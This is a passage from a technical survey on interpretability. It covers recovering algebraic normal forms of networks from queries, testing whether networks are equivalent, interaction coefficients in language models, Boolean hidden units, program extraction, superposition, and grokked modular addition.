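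With K = 6, MACCHIATO usually can't learn a function of eight inputs perfectly, however much data it has. An XOR of functions of six inputs has degree at most 6, while a random function of eight inputs has degree 7 or 8 with probability 511/512. This limit alone would reduce accuracy only slightly, because changing at most two of the 256 truth-table entries is always enough to reduce the degree to 6 or less. Most of the 8.2% error on the complete truth table must therefore come from how the method searches for corrections, or from stopping after 20 stages.

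## Recovering the polynomial of a network that can only be queried

Ghoukasian and Kratsios can write their networks in ANF because they know the circuit behind each one. Often we don't know the circuit. If the network also has too many inputs for a truth table, we can only query it by choosing inputs and recording the outputs. We can still recover its ANF with a manageable number of queries if the ANF has a low degree or few monomials.

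The polynomial is easier to recover when we know its degree is low. By the coefficient rule, the coefficient of a monomial with d variables depends on the network's outputs at 2^d inputs, none of which has more than d ones. If we know that a network with 256 inputs has degree at most 3, we can recover its polynomial by querying every input with at most three ones, which takes about 2.8 million queries. If the polynomial has few monomials but we don't know its degree, we need other methods.

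### A fixed list of inputs

*On zero-testing and interpolation of k-sparse multivariate polynomials over finite fields* (Clausen, Dress and colleagues, 1991) studies how many queries it takes to tell whether a polynomial with at most t monomials is 0 everywhere. To compare two networks, we can test whether their difference function is 0 everywhere. This function has at most 2t monomials if each network's ANF has at most t.

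Dress and Grabmeier restate the answer for 0/1 inputs in *On zero-testing and interpolation of sparse character sums*. Querying every input with at most ⌊log₂ t⌋ zeros is enough, and no shorter list of queries works.

To see why the list is long enough, we write the polynomial as x_n·g + h, where g and h don't contain x_n. Setting x_n to 1 leaves g + h. If this isn't always 0, we keep x_n = 1 and move on to the next variable. If it is always 0, then g = h, and setting x_n to 0 leaves h, which has half as many monomials as the original polynomial. The number of monomials can halve at most log2 t times, so setting at most log2 t variables to 0 and the rest to 1 gives an input where the polynomial is 1.

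The list can't be shorter because, for each input on it, some polynomial with at most t monomials is 1 only at that input. For example, (1 + x1)x2x3 has two monomials and is 1 only at 011. Choosing each query based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because if every output so far is 0 and we have skipped one input on the list, the network may still output 1 there.

For two networks with 256 inputs and at most 10 monomials each, the list has about 178 million inputs. With at most 100 monomials each, it has about 13.5 trillion, which would take five months at a million queries per second. Clausen and colleagues show that t + 1 queries would suffice if the variables could also take values in a much larger number system. We could evaluate a written polynomial on those values, but we can run the network only on bits. *The complexity of sparse polynomial interpolation over finite fields* (Werther,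 1994) gives an algorithm that reconstructs the polynomial using only bits as inputs.

### Learning from counterexamples

*Learning sparse multivariate polynomials over a field with queries and counterexamples* (Schapire and Sellie, 1993) avoids the long list by also allowing equivalence queries. In each one, the learner proposes a polynomial and receives either confirmation or an input on which the polynomial is wrong. The algorithm exactly recovers any polynomial with n inputs and t monomials, regardless of degree, using at most nt + 2 equivalence queries and (nt + 1)(t² + 3t)/2 ordinary ones. For 256 inputs and 100 monomials, those limits are 25,602 equivalence queries and about 132 million ordinary queries.

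If we had the weights, a SAT solver could answer the equivalence queries. Without them, random inputs can replace the queries, as *Efficiently Testing Sparse GF(2) Polynomials* (Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues, 2008) explains. We run the network on random inputs and compare its outputs with the proposal's. If they agree on about 4,600 inputs in a row, we can be 99% confident that the proposal is wrong on less than 0.1% of all inputs. The ANF we recover is then approximate and may differ from the network's in many monomials.

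We don't have to know in advance that the network's ANF is short. Every polynomial the algorithm proposes has at most t monomials, so if the network's ANF has more, no proposal is confirmed. If nt + 2 equivalence queries pass without a confirmation, the algorithm can report that the ANF has more than t monomials. This conclusion requires exact equivalence queries, since testing on random inputs may miss a rare error.

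Later algorithms use fewer queries when a small error rate is acceptable. *Almost Optimal Proper Learning and Testing Polynomials* (Bshouty, 2022) gives one whose query count grows almost linearly with t, whereas the count for all earlier ones grew at least quadratically. *Non-Adaptive Proper Learning Polynomials* (Bshouty, 2022) gives an algorithm that fixes all its queries in advance and needs (t/ε)^γ · log n of them for an error rate of ε, with γ between 2.66 and 6.922. A fixed list is convenient for comparing many networks because each network has to be run on it only once.

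### Finding a small polynomial

The following algorithm is simpler than Schapire and Sellie's but becomes slow when the degree is high. It adapts a method that Erginbas, Kang and colleagues developed for ordinary addition in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026). Their method sorts the monomials into bins and uses queries to find the sum of the coefficients in each bin. For example, setting x1 to 0 removes every monomial that contains x1, so the change in the output is the sum for that bin.

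With XOR, a bin's sum is 1 if the bin contains an odd number of monomials and 0 if it contains an even number. An odd bin can't be empty, and when we split it in two, one of the halves must be odd. So we can keep splitting the odd half until a single monomial remains.

Suppose the network's ANF is x1 + x2x3 + x3x4, which we don't know. It answers 1 on the input 1111, so the total number of monomials is odd. We then split on one variable at a time:

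| Bin to check | Queries and answers | XOR | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without x1 | 0111: 0 | 0 | Keep the monomials with x1 |
| With x1, without x2 | 1011: 0, 0011: 1 | 1 | Exclude x2 |
| With x1, without x2 or x3 | 1001: 1, 0001: 0 | 1 | Exclude x3 |
| With x1, without x2, x3 or x4 | 1000: 1, 0000: 0 | 1 | The monomial is x1 |

Our first guess is now x1. We try random inputs until the network and the guess differ, for example at 0110, where the network outputs 1 and the guess gives 0. We then split their difference function in the same way, starting from the variables that are 1 in this input, and get x2x3. After we add this term, the two still differ at 1011, which leads to x3x4. With that term added too, the guess is correct on all inputs.

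XOR needs its own method because monomials in the same bin can cancel, as the two in the bin without x1 do in the first row of the table. Erginbas and colleagues discard any bin whose sum is 0, which is safe only if the coefficients in a nonempty bin never add up to 0. With XOR, any two monomials in the same bin cancel. Treating the network's answers as ordinary numbers doesn't solve this, because a OR b is then a + b − ab, and the coefficients of the two terms that contain a add up to 0.

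Once we know that the monomial contains some r variables, checking a bin takes 2^r queries. For a network with 256 inputs and 100 monomials of degree at most 3, the splits take at most 256 × 8 × 100 = 204,800 queries. We also need an average of at most eight random inputs per monomial to find the disagreements.

### A random test for equivalence

This last figure comes from the degree, because a nonzero function of degree d is 1 on at least a 2^(−d) fraction of inputs.

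This gives a test for equivalence that doesn't require learning either ANF. Suppose the difference function of two networks has degree at most d. If the networks aren't equivalent, one random input fails to reveal it with probability at most 1 − 2^(−d). Independent inputs multiply these probabilities, so k random inputs all miss the difference with probability at most

(1 − 2^(−d))^k.

For d = 3, k = 100 inputs could miss a difference between the networks with probability (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. For d = 10, the same 100 inputs could miss a difference with probability 0.91, so the networks' agreement on them is very weak evidence that they compute the same function. To bring the probability down to one in a million, we need 104 inputs for d = 3, about 14,100 for d = 10 and 14.5 million for d = 20. These numbers don't depend on how many input variables the networks have or how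 many monomials are in their polynomials.

Without a bound on the degree, agreement on 100 random inputs would only show, with 95% confidence, that the networks disagree on less than 3% of inputs. If the degree is at most 3, the networks either agree on every input or disagree on at least 12.5% of them, so a disagreement rate below 3% must be 0.

Sometimes the architecture limits the degree. In a three-layer logic gate network, each output bit depends on at most eight inputs, so its degree is at most 8. If we can read all 300 output bits of two such networks, about 5,000 random inputs are enough to compare every pair of corresponding bits, with a one-in-a-million chance of missing a difference. This guarantee doesn't apply if we compare only the final votes, which can have a much higher degree.

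The bound also assumes that every bit string is equally likely. In a one-hot code with ten values, a single bit has degree 1 but is 1 on only a tenth of the valid inputs. A similar bound holds for the reduced ANFs from the previous section. If every feature has at most B values and no monomial involves more than d features, a nonzero difference is 1 on at least a fraction B^(−d) of valid inputs. For B = 10 and d = 3, we need about 13,800 random valid inputs instead of 104.

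### When the degree is unknown

We usually don't know the degree of a trained network, and it may well be high. The coefficient rule implies that a function has full degree n exactly when it outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs. Half of all functions do, and changing any single output switches whether a function has full degree. If two networks disagree on only one input, their difference function outputs 1 only on that input, so it has degree n.

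Even a single neuron can cause this problem, since threshold neurons often have long ANFs of high degree. For example, a neuron that computes the OR of 256 inputs and a network that always outputs 1 differ only on the all-zeros input, and 100 random inputs would include it with probability below 10^(−75).

We can test the degree with queries, but only approximately. *Testing low-degree polynomials over GF(2)* (Alon, Kaufman and colleagues, 2003) gives a test that always accepts a function of degree at most d. The test rejects with probability at least 2/3 if at least a share ε of the function's outputs would have to change to bring its degree down to d or less. Repeating the test makes a wrong acceptance less likely. The number of queries is proportional to 1/ε + d·4^d, whose second term is 192 for d = 3 but about 10 million for d = 10.

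A network that passes may still have full degree, because a few exceptional inputs are enough to raise it that far. Suppose two networks each differ from some polynomial of degree at most 3 on at most 1% of inputs. If both are close to the same polynomial, they disagree on at most 2% of inputs. If the polynomials are different, the polynomials disagree on at least 12.5% of inputs, so the networks disagree on at least 10.5%. A random sample can easily tell these cases apart, but it can't show that the networks agree everywhere.

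A monomial of degree m is 1 on only a 2^(−m) fraction of inputs, so Diakonikolas and colleagues can discard the highest-degree monomials of an ANF that has few monomials with little error. If an ANF has 100 monomials, deleting all those with 14 or more variables changes at most about 0.6% of the outputs. They also give a test of whether a function is close to one whose ANF has at most t monomials, and the number of queries it needs depends on t and the allowed error but not on the number of inputs. This would not help with the OR neuron, because its ANF has nearly every possible monomial.

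### Real coefficients instead of bits

The AND interactions that Lou and colleagues compare between language models are the coefficients of a real-valued version of the ANF. Each variable stands for a word of the prompt (or a patch of an image), and the coefficient of a set S is

F(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · f(T),

where f(T) is the network's score with all words outside T masked. Calculating these coefficients is called the Möbius transform. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) identifies them with Harsanyi dividends, which John Harsanyi introduced in game theory in 1963.

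*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a BERT model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but the pair has a large positive one. The coefficients add up to a score of 0.98. Masking "never" removes every coefficient that involves it, and the score falls to −0.96.

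Calculating every coefficient takes 2^n queries, so Kang and colleagues look for the few that matter. Their method uses queries to obtain sums of coefficients, grouped in several different ways, and identifies any coefficient that is the only nonzero one in its group. It then subtracts this coefficient from every other sum that includes it, which may allow it to identify more coefficients. If K coefficients are nonzero and lie at random positions, the method needs on the order of K·n queries. If each of these coefficients involves at most t inputs, the method needs on the order of K·t·log n queries, even with some noise in the scores.

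In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 nonzero coefficients, Kang and colleagues recovered the function perfectly from about 100,000 queries, a 10^(−296) share of the possible inputs. They also studied three trained models with about 20 inputs each, including two BERT models. A few thousand coefficients out of about a million reproduced the scores almost exactly. But as they acknowledge, the positions of real interactions are probably not random, because words that interact strongly in pairs are also likely to appear together in larger sets.

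Erginbas and colleagues drop the assumption that the positions are random. Their bin-splitting method needs on the order of s·d·log(n/d) queries to recover s coefficients of degree at most d, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a factor of about log s. They tested it on networks of logic gates and of chemical reactions, with up to 3,719 variables, but not on neural networks. The method requires exact scores, and they leave noisy scores as an open question.

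A function with a short ANF can have a very long real-valued polynomial. For the XOR of n bits, the real coefficient of every nonempty set S is (−2)^(|S|−1), so the XOR of 20 bits has 20 monomials in ANF and 1,048,575 nonzero real coefficients. The ANF of a function that outputs bits never has more monomials than its real polynomial, because it contains only the monomials whose real coefficients are odd.

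The scores that trained networks output seem much better suited to the real-valued form than XOR is. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, prove that few large interactions are usually needed if the average score rises steadily and smoothly as more inputs are unmasked. XOR violates both conditions, since its output alternates between 0 and 1 as more bits are turned on. In image classifiers, language models and a network for 3D shapes, they found an average of 10 to 79 large interactions per input, depending on the model. Keeping the 100 largest reproduced the scores with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, they used only nine or ten variables per input, so they were fitting at most 1,024 scores with 100 coefficients.

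### Whether the same interactions recur in other models

Lou and colleagues measured how much of a model's score comes from interactions it shares with another model. Between the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, this share was 61% to 77%. Older models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B shared less with the others.

By number, though, most interactions were not shared. A typical prompt had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 that were not. Chen and colleagues measure transfer as the fraction of a model's interactions that all the compared models have in common. From these counts, that fraction is at most 28%.

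The two results are compatible because Lou and colleagues add up the interactions in each group before comparing the totals. Suppose the shared interactions contribute +3 and the others contribute +5 and −4. The totals are 3 and 1, so the shared interactions account for 75% of the score, although the others are three times as large in absolute terms. Lou and colleagues interpret this cancellation as a sign that the interactions found in only one model are mostly noise. That may be right, but these interactions may not cancel when some of the words are masked, so they can still change the score and must be included in an equivalence test.

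Zhang, Ren and Lou compared two pairs of language models and found that interactions of only one or two words were shared most. They also trained a second copy of a network on the test data and checked which of the original's interactions reappeared. The second copy reproduced more than 70% of the effect of single-variable interactions, but only 33% of the effect of six-variable interactions.

Some interactions also recur across inputs. For a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 interactions between parts of the face covered 83% of the large interactions in an average photograph. For a network that recognises motorbikes from 3D shapes, a list of 100 covered 69%. With nine parts there are only about 1,000 possible interactions, so each list contains about a tenth of them.

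This is much weaker than equivalence. Lou and colleagues masked different subsets of ten words in each prompt and measured the score of one possible next word. Even if two models shared every interaction at exactly the same strength, that would show only that they give that word the same score on the 1,024 masked versions of one prompt.

### Why small changes affect the two kinds of coefficient differently

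Real coefficients change gradually with the score. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) lists linearity among their properties, so adding the scores of two models adds their coefficients. The difference between two models' coefficients is therefore the Möbius transform of the difference between their scores. If the scores differ by at most ε on every masked input, the coefficients for a set of m words differ by at most 2^m·ε, because each coefficient is a signed sum of 2^m scores.

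For ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.04 for a pair of words but 10.24 for a set of ten. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that a little noise in the output can significantly change the interactions of large sets. Real coefficients are therefore stable enough for comparing networks only when the sets are small.

Each ANF coefficient is 0 or 1, so it can't change by a small amount. Suppose a network with three inputs outputs 1 when its score is at least 0.5, and further training raises its score on 000 from 0.49 to 0.51. All eight coefficients of the score's real polynomial change by 0.02, some up and some down. But the output on 000 changes from 0 to 1, which flips all eight ANF coefficients.

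The real coefficients are stable here because they describe the score. Ordinary addition does not explain the stability, because if we apply the Möbius transform to the output bits, still with ordinary addition, the same training step changes all eight coefficients by 1. A drawback of this stability is that networks with nearly identical interactions can give different outputs. The networks before and after this training step differ by only 0.02 in each real coefficient, but they disagree on one of the eight inputs.

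## ReLU networks trained on truth tables: how many hidden units are Boolean

A ReLU network can compute a Boolean function even if some of its hidden units don't. One example is the small network that Ghoukasian and Kratsios use in place of an XOR gate:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), output = h1 − 2·h2.

| x1 x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
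| 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output has the ANF x1 + x2, and h2 has x1x2. But h1 counts the inputs that are on, so it takes three values and has no ANF. So we can't compare this network's mechanism with another's by writing an ANF for every hidden unit. How much this matters depends on how many hidden units in trained networks take more than two values, as h1 does.

### Counting the two-valued units

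In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) measured how many hidden units are Boolean, meaning that the unit takes at most two distinct values over all 0/1 inputs. They turn such a unit into a bit by writing 1 wherever it has the same value as on the all-zeros input, and 0 elsewhere. A unit and its negation then get the same ANF, so there is no need to choose which value to call 1.

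Each task was a Boolean function given by a logical formula. They trained the networks on the whole truth table and counted a task as solved only if every row was right, so the experiment tests whether networks can fit a function, not whether they generalise. They compared ReLU networks of three sizes with a model of their own, the stochastic Boolean circuit:

| Model | Average parameters | Tasks solved | Two-valued units, first layer | Two-valued units, average over hidden layers |
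|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | 368 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 20.9% |
| Medium ReLU network | 683 | 99.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% |
| Large ReLU network | 1,154 | 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Stochastic Boolean circuit | | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |

Whenever two of these networks solve the same task, their outputs have the same ANF. But we could write an ANF for only about a fifth of the hidden units.

A stochastic Boolean circuit resembles a logic gate network, but training also chooses the connections. Each node has one set of probabilities for choosing its two inputs from the previous layer and another for choosing one of the 16 gates. Drawing a choice at every node gives a valid circuit whatever the probabilities are. Li and colleagues prove that for any Boolean function, given enough nodes, some setting of the probabilities produces that function in almost every draw.

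Before training, Li and colleagues used the truth table to find pairs of inputs that carry a lot of information about the output, and made the first layer more likely to select them. In early tuning runs, the best settings with this adjustment solved 87% of tasks and the best without it solved 75%, though the runs also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues calculated the 97.1% from the trained model's predictions and extracted a circuit in a separate step, so the circuit could still differ from the model, as it can after hardening.

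### Do the other units compute without logic?

Li and colleagues say that the low share of Boolean units casts doubt on the reasoning abilities of ordinary networks. The XOR network above is a counterexample. Half of its hidden units fail the test, but it is right on every input and its steps are easy to follow. It counts the inputs that are on, then subtracts 2 if both are. A low share does mean that we can't read every neuron as a logic gate, but a network can also do logic by counting.

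The test also fails units for small variations in their output. For example, the unit max(0, x1 + x2 + 0.01x3 − 1.1) outputs 0.9 or 0.91 when x1 and x2 are both on, and 0 otherwise. For most purposes it computes x1 AND x2, but it fails because it takes three values. The test is lenient in another way, because a unit that outputs 0 on every input passes.

Random weights alone would produce a low share of Boolean units. Li and colleagues prove that a ReLU unit with B inputs, random weights and no bias fails to be Boolean with probability at least 1 − (B + 2)/2^B, which is 78% for five inputs and 98.8% for ten. Ordinary training does nothing to make a unit's values coincide, so we should expect a low share after training whether or not the network has learned a logical rule. The 100% share for stochastic Boolean circuits follows from their design and is equally weak evidence of what they learned.

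The result depends on the valid inputs too. If x1 and x2 can't both be 1, h1 takes only two values.

Li and colleagues also converted each unit's output to a bit, writing 1 whenever it was at least as high as the unit's output on the all-zeros input. About 47% of first-layer units then exactly matched an input, its negation or a two-input gate. However, most of the exact matches across the hidden layers were with the gate that always outputs 1, and Li and colleagues warn against reading the matches as evidence of logic.

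The choice of threshold probably explains many of these constant gates. A ReLU unit is never negative, so if it is 0 on the all-zeros input, it is at or above the threshold on every input. In the XOR network, both h1 and h2 would be classified as "always 1", although h2 is exactly x1 AND x2. We therefore can't tell from the matches how many units act as gates.

### Coding three values in two bits

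We can describe h1 without losing information if we use more than one bit. There are three natural bits to choose from, and any two of them determine h1:

| Bit | ANF |
|---|---|
| 1 when h1 = 0 | 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 (NOR) |
| 1 when h1 = 1 | x1 + x2 (XOR) |
| 1 when h1 = 2 | x1x2 (AND) |

If we choose the last two, which are the binary digits of h1, the first layer seems to have computed XOR already. If we choose the first and the last, it seems to have computed NOR and AND, which the output layer combines into XOR. The weights are the same in both cases, so this is another way one XOR network can have several interpretations.

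The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of values. Three values can receive different two-bit codes in 24 ways, which reduce to the three choices above if we ignore negations and the order of the bits. Eight values have 8! = 40,320 three-bit codes, or 840 after the same reduction. Sixteen values have about 21 trillion four-bit codes, which reduce to 54 billion.

When a unit takes many values, the bits that encode them may also be uninformative. The unit max(0, x1 + 2x2 + 4x3) has a different value on each of its eight inputs, and the binary digits of that value are just x1, x2 and x3. Under this encoding, the unit only copies the input, so all of the logic must be in later layers.

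We can avoid choosing a code by writing one ANF for each value, as in the table. Two units then have the same set of ANFs exactly when they group the inputs in the same way. However, these ANFs leave out the sizes of the values, which the next layer uses. If the values are evenly spaced, as they are for h1, it may be better to treat them as integers.

### Turning recurrent networks into programs

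Recoding has worked on some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns such networks into Python programs:

1. It searches for a small network that performs the task with 100% test accuracy.
2. It simplifies the weights, using symmetries that leave the function unchanged.
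3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or integers.
4. It looks for short formulas that give the next state and the output.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, a and b. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program sets a to b XOR c XOR d, and b to 1 if at least two of b, c and d are 1. Here a is the digit of the sum and b is the carry, as in addition by hand. In ANF, the two updates are

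b + c + d and bc + bd + cd.

There are 24 ways to assign the four two-bit codes to four clusters. Michaud and colleagues try all of them and keep the one that gives the shortest program. For example, suppose we replaced the carry b with e = a + b, where + is XOR. The bits a and e distinguish the same four states, but a hand calculation gives updates with 4 and 9 monomials instead of 3 and 3, so the rule favours the carry. The rule would also let us compare two networks, as long as we break ties between equally short programs in the same way for both.

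MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already removed tasks that the networks couldn't learn, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks from examples, but it missed 13 that MIPS solved.

They describe two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of integers, so no short formula fitted it. Other networks, such as those that found the most frequent digit, stored information in continuous values and had no clusters to label. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), adds that the results did not depend much on how closely the states had to fit a grid of integers.

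The number of codes may also explain some failures, though Michaud and colleagues don't give this explanation. MIPS found the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four, for which the hidden state has to record the current parity and the last three bits. That makes 16 states and about 21 trillion codes.

For recurrent networks, we can also extract logic without treating hidden units as bits. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that compute the parity of a stream of bits and describes how to extract a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Every hidden state becomes a state of the automaton, and states with the same activations merge. If we also merge states that give the same outputs however the sequence continues, we get the smallest automaton for the task, which is unique apart from the names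 of its states. It is therefore a canonical form for sequences of every length, whereas an ANF covers only one length.

An exact result about the extracted machine may not hold for the network. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that their adder is correct for all binary numbers, but the proof applies only to the Python program. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own extracted machines and states extra conditions under which the proofs also hold for the networks.

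### Programs from transformers

Later work has moved from recurrent networks to transformers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer to make programs easy to extract. By the end of training, each attention head copies a single earlier value and each small subnetwork usually combines two values. On 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, the extracted programs were perfect on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also worked, with small errors, on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle.

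For one task, the XOR of the last two bits, the program simplified to x + y − 2xy in ordinary arithmetic. Before simplification, it contained an intermediate value that was about −0.01, −1.47 or 0.63 when zero, one or two of the bits were on, respectively. Like h1, this value is not Boolean, but it is part of an exact computation of XOR.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from more ordinary transformers, in the style of GPT-2. They translate each one into RASP, a programming language that mirrors a transformer's operations, then remove the parts that hardly affect the program's answers. This often gave short programs for models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it failed for models that didn't. They accept a program if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs, which is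 reasonable for explaining a model but too loose for testing equivalence.

### Neurons that carry several ANDs

A hidden unit can also be hard to interpret because it contributes to several computations at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that a network with more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature, so each neuron responds to several. This is called superposition, and it works when only a few features are active at a time.

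Networks can compute in superposition as well as store features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies a layer that must provide the AND of every pair of its inputs, when only a few inputs are on. The following example, constructed by hand, does this for seven inputs with seven neurons, although there are 21 pairs. Each neuron adds up four inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU:

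| Neuron | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs it reads | 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Suppose at most two inputs are ever on. A neuron then outputs 1 if it reads both of them, and 0 otherwise. Each pair of inputs appears together in exactly two neurons, and no other pair appears in both of those. To find x1 AND x2, we average C and D:

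| Inputs that are on | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reaches 1 only when x1 and x2 are both on, so a threshold of 0.75 gives the right answer. The same method works for all 21 pairs.

Thresholding a single neuron gives something else. On the valid inputs, neuron D has the ANF

x1x2 + x1x3 + x1x6 + x2x3 + x2x6 + x3x6.

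This correctly describes D, but it isn't one of the ANDs that the next layer uses. Comparing networks neuron by neuron can also show differences that don't matter. Renumbering the inputs gives 30 such arrangements, some of which share no neurons, and all of them provide the same 21 ANDs. Over all 128 bit strings, each neuron takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so this layer would have no Boolean units by Li and colleagues' test.

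The ANDs become unreliable when more inputs are on. If inputs 1, 3 and 5 are on, C and D both output 1, so the layer's result for x1 AND x2 is wrongly true. Five other pairs are also wrong, because the pairs share neurons. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for random arrangements and show that making the expected number of errors vanish can take more dimensions than making all outputs correct with high probability, because rare cases can cause many errors at once.

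Larger constructions spread each AND over more neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one in which each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, and the readout for a pair averages all the neurons that read both inputs. For d inputs and an error of at most ε, the required number of neurons grows as (log d)^8/ε². This is far fewer neurons than pairs, but only when d is very large. For 1,000 inputs, (log d)^8 is about 5 million with natural logarithms, while there are only 499,500 pairs.

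Small errors can add up over many layers, so the construction alternates layers of ANDs with layers that correct errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two versions of this approach. With approximate linear readouts, d neurons can provably imitate a circuit about d^1.5 gates wide, and with a threshold after each stage, the circuit can be close to d² gates wide.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce superposed computation. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained 50 ReLU neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. When the training penalised large errors heavily, the network gave each input its own small set of neurons, much as in the example. Hand-designed networks of the same kind confirmed this description. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied networks that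 approximated each pairwise AND with a dense combination of neurons.

Few units were Boolean in Li and colleagues' experiment, probably less because of superposition than because other units count, as h1 does, or have slightly uneven weights. The networks trained on every row of the truth table, where on average half of the inputs are on, so they couldn't rely on only a few being on, as superposition does.

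For both kinds of network, we can compare whole layers instead of single neurons by recording which inputs give a layer the same list of values. All 30 arrangements of the seven neurons match under this comparison, because each gives a different list for each of the 21 pairs and all zeros for the other valid inputs. The method needs no thresholds and no code. But a layer with uneven weights may give a different list for every input, and any two such layers would then look the same, even if the rest of the network used them differently.

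## Same outputs, different algorithms: modular addition and permutation detection

To add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, we add them as usual and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. Networks trained on modular addition give exact answers by working with angles and waves instead of bits. The ANF of such a network is easy to write down, but it doesn't show that the network uses angles.

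### The ANF is the addition table

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task. The network receives each number as one active bit among 113 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. If we take the highest-scoring answer as the output, the network computes 113 Boolean functions, one per answer.

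The paper doesn't use ANF, so the following is a hand calculation. Call the bits of the first number x_0, …, x_112 and those of the second y_0, …, y_112. For the answer c, a correct network has the ANF

f_c = XOR of the 113 products x_i·y_j with i + j equal to c modulo 113.

For c = 5 the products are x_0y_5, x_1y_4, ..., x_5y_0 and x_6y_112, x_7y_111, ..., x_112y_6. When the network adds a and b, the only product of an x and a y that equals 1 is x_a·y_b, and f_c contains it exactly when c is the right answer.

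This form is unique on valid inputs if we require every monomial to contain one bit from each number, because there are 12,769 such products and 12,769 valid inputs. Dropping one bit of each one-hot code, as we did for logic gate networks, also gives a unique form, but a longer one. If we drop x_0 and y_0, the form for the answer 0 has 12,657 monomials and the form for every other answer has 335.

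Each product is 1 on exactly one valid input, so here the number of differing monomials does measure disagreement. If a network answers 6 to 2 + 3, the product x_2y_3 moves from f_5 to f_6 and nothing else changes. But the 113 ANFs are then the addition table in another notation, so we learn no more from comparing them than from running both networks on all 12,769 pairs.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began to generalise. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. They then worked out the algorithm from the weights. For a whole number k, the frequency, let w_k = 2πk/113. The network

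1. turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b into cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), which places each number on a circle,
2. multiplies and combines these values to get the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b), by the angle-sum rules of trigonometry (the cosine of a sum of two angles, for example, is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines),
3. computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c, and
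4. adds up the results for several values of k to get the score of c.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer, but with a single frequency the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If their cosines are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, according to a hand calculation.

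Several measurements support this account. Cosines of this form explain 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mostly to a single frequency, and replacing their outputs with formulas in sines and cosines did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss (the error that training minimises), while removing everything except these five reduced it by 70%.

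Another network could use different frequencies and have the same ANFs. Because k and 113 − k give the same waves up to sign, there are 56 distinct frequencies and about 3.8 million sets of five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the choice as a kind of lottery, in which frequencies compete within each neuron during training and the winner depends on the neuron's random starting weights.

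Networks can also have similar mechanisms but very different ANFs. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies ReLU networks in which each neuron's input weights approximate a square wave. The phase, or horizontal shift, of the neuron's output weights equals the sum of its two input phases. This pattern was still largely present in networks trained with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of sums right. Idealised networks built from the phases of these failed networks reached 95.8% accuracy. An ANF comparison would show that the failed networks don't add correctly, but not that they contain most of the structure needed to do so.

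### The clock and the pizza

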